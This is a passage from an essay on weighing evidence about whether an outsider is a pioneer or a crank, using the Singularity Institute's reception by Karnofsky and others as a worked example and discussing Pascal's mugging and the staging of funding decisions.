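| Answers the strongest critic and concedes a costly point | 4 | 4 to 10 |
| Makes dated claims that opponents can score | 2 | 8 to 10 |
| Has more misses than hits so far | 0.5 | 4 to 10 |
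| Seriously tried to recruit mainstream researchers and failed | 1.25 | 5 to 10 |

The outsider now has a one in three chance of being a pioneer. The failed forecasts lowered the odds by as much as the willingness to make them had raised them, but making no forecasts would have been worse. If 40 percent of pioneers and 20 percent of cranks make claims that can be scored, then 60 percent of pioneers and 80 percent of cranks make none, a ratio of 0.75. An outsider who made none would end up with odds of 3.75 to 10, or a chance of about 27 percent.

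### Markers that go together

In the earlier example, pioneers were 4 times as likely as cranks to publish corrections. Suppose that 60 percent of pioneers and 20 percent of cranks thank their critics by name, a ratio of 3. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 10 by both ratios gives odds of 12 to 10, or a 55 percent chance that someone who does both is a pioneer.

But suppose that people who publish corrections nearly always thank their critics too. Among those who publish corrections, 90 percent of the pioneers and 80 percent of the cranks do so. In a group of 1,100 outsiders, the two calculations look like this:

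| | Pioneers | Cranks | Chance of being a pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Publish corrections | 60 | 150 | 29% |
| Do both, if the habits were unrelated | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| Do both, given that the habits go together | 54 | 120 | 31% |

The judge has already seen the first marker, so the correct ratio for the second is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. The thanks therefore raise the chance only from 29 to 31 percent.

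The error grows quickly with more markers. Five signs of good manners with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 243, turning odds of 1 to 10 into about 24 to 1. If all five come from the same habit, the judge has seen only one sign, and the odds are only 3 to 10. A simple precaution is to group related markers and choose a single ratio for the group. Two markers probably belong together if someone who knew about the first wouldn't be surprised by the second.

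### The Singularity Institute at three dates

In the table below, each column uses only what an outside judge could have known at the time.

| Marker | 2012 | 2016 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with critics | Fairly good: admitted serious faults, but had published no clear answer on tools and agents | Fairly good: opened its research to review, but often put researchers off | Mixed: debates named critics, but stays certain as its arguments change |
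| Scorable claims | Poor: few had probabilities | Better: predicted its own reviews | Mixed: some bets, but its main claim can't be scored in time |
| Track record | Poor: no nanotechnology by 2010, and no AI of its own | Still poor | Mixed: fast AI progress, but from huge companies, not a small team |
| Recruitment | Weak: very few AI researchers | Strong for the question, weak for its own research | Very strong for the question, divided on the answer |

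The 2012 column is the hardest to interpret. A sympathizer could cite one secondhand remark. In the 2011 exchange that GiveWell published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as having told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right." Karnofsky looked at two famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and found no public statement in which either endorsed the institute's specific views. After hearing them speak at its conferences, he thought they probably disagreed with the institute.

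A skeptic could use the Singularity Institute's management problems as evidence about its research. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. One reader noticed that the institute had ignored standard advice on running a nonprofit and wondered whether it was also ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That is a reasonable worry about the institute's answers, but poor management is very weak evidence about whether the value alignment problem deserves study.

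Here are three judges' calculations of the chance that the institute had raised a question worth studying. Each starts at odds of 1 to 10 and multiplies them by the ratios for engagement, scorable claims, track record and recruitment, in that order.

| Judge | 2012 | 2016 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29, so 3% | 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 5 = 2.4, so 19% | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 15 = 6, so 38% |
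| In between | 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.2, so 11% | 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 10 = 15, so 60% | 2 × 1 × 1 × 40 = 80, so 89% |
| Sympathizer | 5 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 6, so 38% | 5 × 1 × 0.8 × 20 = 80, so 89% | 4 × 1 × 2 × 100 = 800, so 99% |

Each column replaces the one before it, because multiplying all three would count the same conduct repeatedly. The evidence available in 2012 moved the judge between the skeptic and the sympathizer only from 9 to 11 percent. The skeptic did not reach the sympathizer's 2012 estimate until the end of 2026.

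Recruitment accounts for most of the change after 2012 for all three judges. If the middle judge ignored the recruits, the result for 2026 would fall from 89 to 17 percent. Any dispute over these figures should therefore focus on whether Russell, Hinton, Bengio and the others joined because the question was good, or because of money, fashion and each other's example. The ratio of 40 already allows for some of these other influences. It would be far larger if each famous recruit counted as independent evidence.

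Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone does much worse, because most of the researchers who took up the question don't share it. Suppose the starting odds for a good question with a correct confident answer are about 1 to 100, and the markers at the end of 2026 multiply them by 3 for the judge in between and by 40 for the sympathizer. The judge in between would then give his near-certainty about a 3 percent chance of being correct, and the sympathizer about 29 percent. The chance of catastrophe is a separate estimate and could be 10 percent even if the near-certainty is badly mistaken.

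### How the weighing goes wrong

Once cranks know which markers judges look for, they can copy them. If the share of cranks who publish corrections rose from 15 to 45 percent because they had read a checklist, the ratio of the pioneers' rate to the cranks' would fall from 4 to about 1.3. Even real candor can be less risky than it looks. After the institute's leaders discussed its failings in public, one reader replied, "I just fell in love with SI." Admissions that win admirers don't show that someone would still admit failings if doing so drove supporters away.

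**Youth and bad manners.** Many young people make grandiose claims, including some who later do good work. Suppose 70 percent of future pioneers and 90 percent of future cranks make such claims at age 20, but 20 percent and 80 percent do at 40. The ratio of pioneers' rate to cranks' rate is then about 0.78 at 20 and 0.25 at 40. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast should therefore still count against him, but less than a similar forecast he made today would. Bad manners also tend to drive recruits away, so a judge who penalizes a rude pioneer for both the manners and the missing recruits is partly counting the same fault twice.

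**A shared social circle** makes arguments more convincing, as does a familiar style. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls suspecting that he and the people around the institute both gave too much weight to arguments "expressed in a particular kind of language." He later came to respect those people's judgment, but it is hard to tell from the outside how much of that was learning and how much was familiarity. Established fields have the same problem. Ginsparg told Collins and colleagues that arXiv's community is "our friends and the friends of our friends." One remedy is to have somebody who dislikes the outsider's circle fill in the ratios separately, then compare the two sets.

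**Hindsight.** Anyone who fills in the 2012 column today knows what happened next, and records from the time can only partly correct for that. In 2012, Karnofsky put the probability at over 90 percent that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would eventually seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He was judging a narrower idea than the value alignment problem, but his estimate shows that a careful reader could be very doubtful at the time. Hindsight can also make a pioneer look worse. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo argues that people now underestimate how hard it was to invent the early arguments, and "how many dumb things we would have said in his position."

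### Which markers are costly to fake

A marker is hard to fake if showing it costs a crank much more than it costs a pioneer.

| Marker | Cheap version | Costly version |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Thanking critics, saying "I may be wrong" | Giving up a plan or an argument that brought in money or supporters |
| Scorable claims | Precise numbers with no date | A list of forecasts that opponents agreed to in advance |
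| Track record | Publicizing the hits | A complete record, with the misses included |
| Recruitment | Signatures from famous people | Giving skeptical recruits control over the research or the budget |
| Outside review | Praise from chosen readers | Letting someone else choose the reviewers and publish what they write |

Offering a bet is weak evidence that someone isn't a crank, because cranks are sincere and expect to win. Gene Ray readily offered $10,000. A long series of wins, under terms the other side helped write, is stronger evidence because it is hard to fake. The judge needs to see the whole list of predictions, since an outsider who makes 100 can find a few good ones to show a newspaper.

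The costly versions of these markers also exclude some pioneers. Someone with no money can't place large bets, and someone without an organization can't give recruits control of a budget. The absence of these markers should count against an outsider only if the outsider had a real chance to provide them.

### Matching the decision to the odds

A decision is worthwhile on average if the chance that the outsider is right, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost, so the lowest acceptable chance is the cost divided by the benefit. The thresholds below are rough guesses for a subject that would matter a good deal if the outsider were right.

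| Decision | What has to be true | What a mistake costs | Lowest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | The outsider is serious | A few hours | 1 in 100 |
| Pay for an investigation | The question is worth studying | A modest sum | 1 in 20 |
| Fund the person | The question is good, and this person can make progress on it | A larger sum, and perhaps a worse field | 1 in 4 |
| Act on the conclusion | The answer is right | Other people's money, freedom or safety | Often above 1 in 2, but lower if the action is cheap and easy to reverse |

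Suppose a retired engineer warns a city that its water pumps, phone masts and traffic lights all rely on the same timing signal and would fail together if it stopped. No agency is responsible for studying the risk of a joint failure. Replacing the equipment would cost $50 million, and a collapse would cost $500 million. The mayor thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the engineer is right and a collapse is coming.

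Deferring to the engineer would be a mistake, because replacing the equipment would cost $50 million and save an average of $15 million (3 percent of $500 million). Replacement would make sense only if the chance of a real problem were above 10 percent. But the city could also pay $200,000 for a study that would detect 90 percent of real problems and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other cases.

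| Choice | Average gain or loss compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Replace everything now | $15 million − $50 million = −$35 million |
| Study first, and replace only if the study finds a problem | $12.2 million − $2.4 million − $0.2 million ≈ +$9.5 million |

The $12.2 million is the chance that the problem is real and the study finds it (3 percent × 90 percent) times the $450 million the city would then save. The $2.4 million is the average cost of false alarms. If the study found a problem, the chance that the engineer was right would rise to about 36 percent, well above the 10 percent needed to justify replacing the equipment. If it found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent, and the mayor could reasonably drop the matter.

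Karnofsky's decisions about the Singularity Institute followed a similar order. GiveWell (2010) advised against donating, but Karnofsky planned to attend the institute's conference and learn more. In 2012 he still refused to recommend the institute but called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause he intended to investigate. He rejected the argument that donors should support an organization just because it is the only one working on their cause. They could instead put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor chooses a recipient. He thought withholding money might also push the institute to improve.

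Funding in stages limits the cost of a mistake. By 2016, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the researchers despite its doubts about their work. It committed to only one year, planned a deeper reassessment two years later, and said it probably wouldn't keep renewing the grant unless it saw a stronger case for the work.

Karnofsky may still have been too slow to investigate. An 11 percent chance in 2012 would already have passed the 1 in 20 threshold, but his organization didn't begin looking into AI until January 2014. He drew much the same lesson, and decided to spend more time investigating strange ideas and to start sooner. He didn't lower his standard for acting on them, and still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

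### Why enormous stakes aren't enough

Dividing the cost by the benefit creates a problem when the claimed benefit is enormous. If an outsider says that $1,000 might save a trillion future lives, even a one in a billion chance of success seems to make it a great bargain. Some of the institute's supporters made this kind of argument to Karnofsky, saying that donors should prefer the institute to every other charity, however small its chance of success.

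Yudkowsky himself had named the flaw in this reasoning. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but multiplying even a minute chance that it's true by that many lives gives an expected death toll that outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky had no formal solution, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. In Bostrom's later dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, a character named Pascal follows the multiplication and gives up his wallet.

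A judge of outsiders also has a practical reason to refuse. Cranks can claim enormous stakes as easily as pioneers can, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that a person who pays such muggers lets anybody control them "just by making a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers." The claims also compete with each other. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* makes this objection to Blaise Pascal's original argument for believing in God in case there is a heaven, since many religions promise an eternity of bliss. Similarly, a donor who gives to one outsider because humanity's future might depend on it has no reason to turn down the next one who makes the same claim.

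The problem remains even when the stakes are real. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger has no magic and only wants a pint of beer. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity's future could be, and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. By that reasoning, almost anything a person does could be the most important thing in the world.

MIRI accepted the objection. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that its most prominent representatives rejected the "even a chance" argument, and he later credited MIRI with consistently opposing it. In a thread called *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, Yudkowsky promised to disown a recorded talk supporting MIRI's work if the talk relied on a chance of 1 in 2,000 or less of saving the world. He had opened the thread by writing its title three times in capital letters, which would score 165 points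 on Baez's index but is not evidence against him.

The talk turned out to contain this estimate:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People eventually build advanced AI | 80% |
| Without safeguards, it kills us | 80% |
| We manage to develop safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason we manage | 30% |
| All four | About 7.7% |

Yudkowsky questioned some of the figures but said that a 7 percent chance of a very large payoff is a sensible reason to act, and is why people start internet companies. A commenter objected that the 30 percent was far too high for a donor to use, because it would have to be the chance that humanity survives with this organization and dies without it. Lowering that figure to 1 percent gives an overall chance of about 1 in 390, and lowering it to 0.1 percent gives about 1 in 3,900, which is below Yudkowsky's limit. The argument therefore depends on the figure that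 donors are least able to estimate.

Yudkowsky had a good answer to the related objection that one donor's money can hardly change the outcome. Any large project relies on many small contributions, each of which changes its chance of success by a minute amount. He thought the donor should ask whether the whole project has a reasonable chance of succeeding. That answer works for a project with good evidence behind it, but the donor still has to find the evidence.

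People also misuse the mugging objection by applying it to any warning with high stakes. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky regretted inventing the term for this reason. The wager fails because the probability is tiny, but a 5 percent chance of human extinction, the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers, isn't. The objection does apply to someone who admits their plan has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and asks for money anyway.

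The same essay describes the opposite mistake, in which a man refuses to pay the mugger because he considers the offer so improbable that no evidence could change his mind. He still doesn't believe the mugger after seeing him tear open the sky to reveal a portal. Ordinary evidence can overcome very long odds, since 20 independent observations that each favor a claim by 2 to 1 multiply its odds by about a million. A judge who turns an outsider away should therefore be able to say what evidence would make them reconsider, as Karnofsky did in 2012 when he wrote that clear public endorsements from Thiel and Kurzweil would shift his views somewhat.
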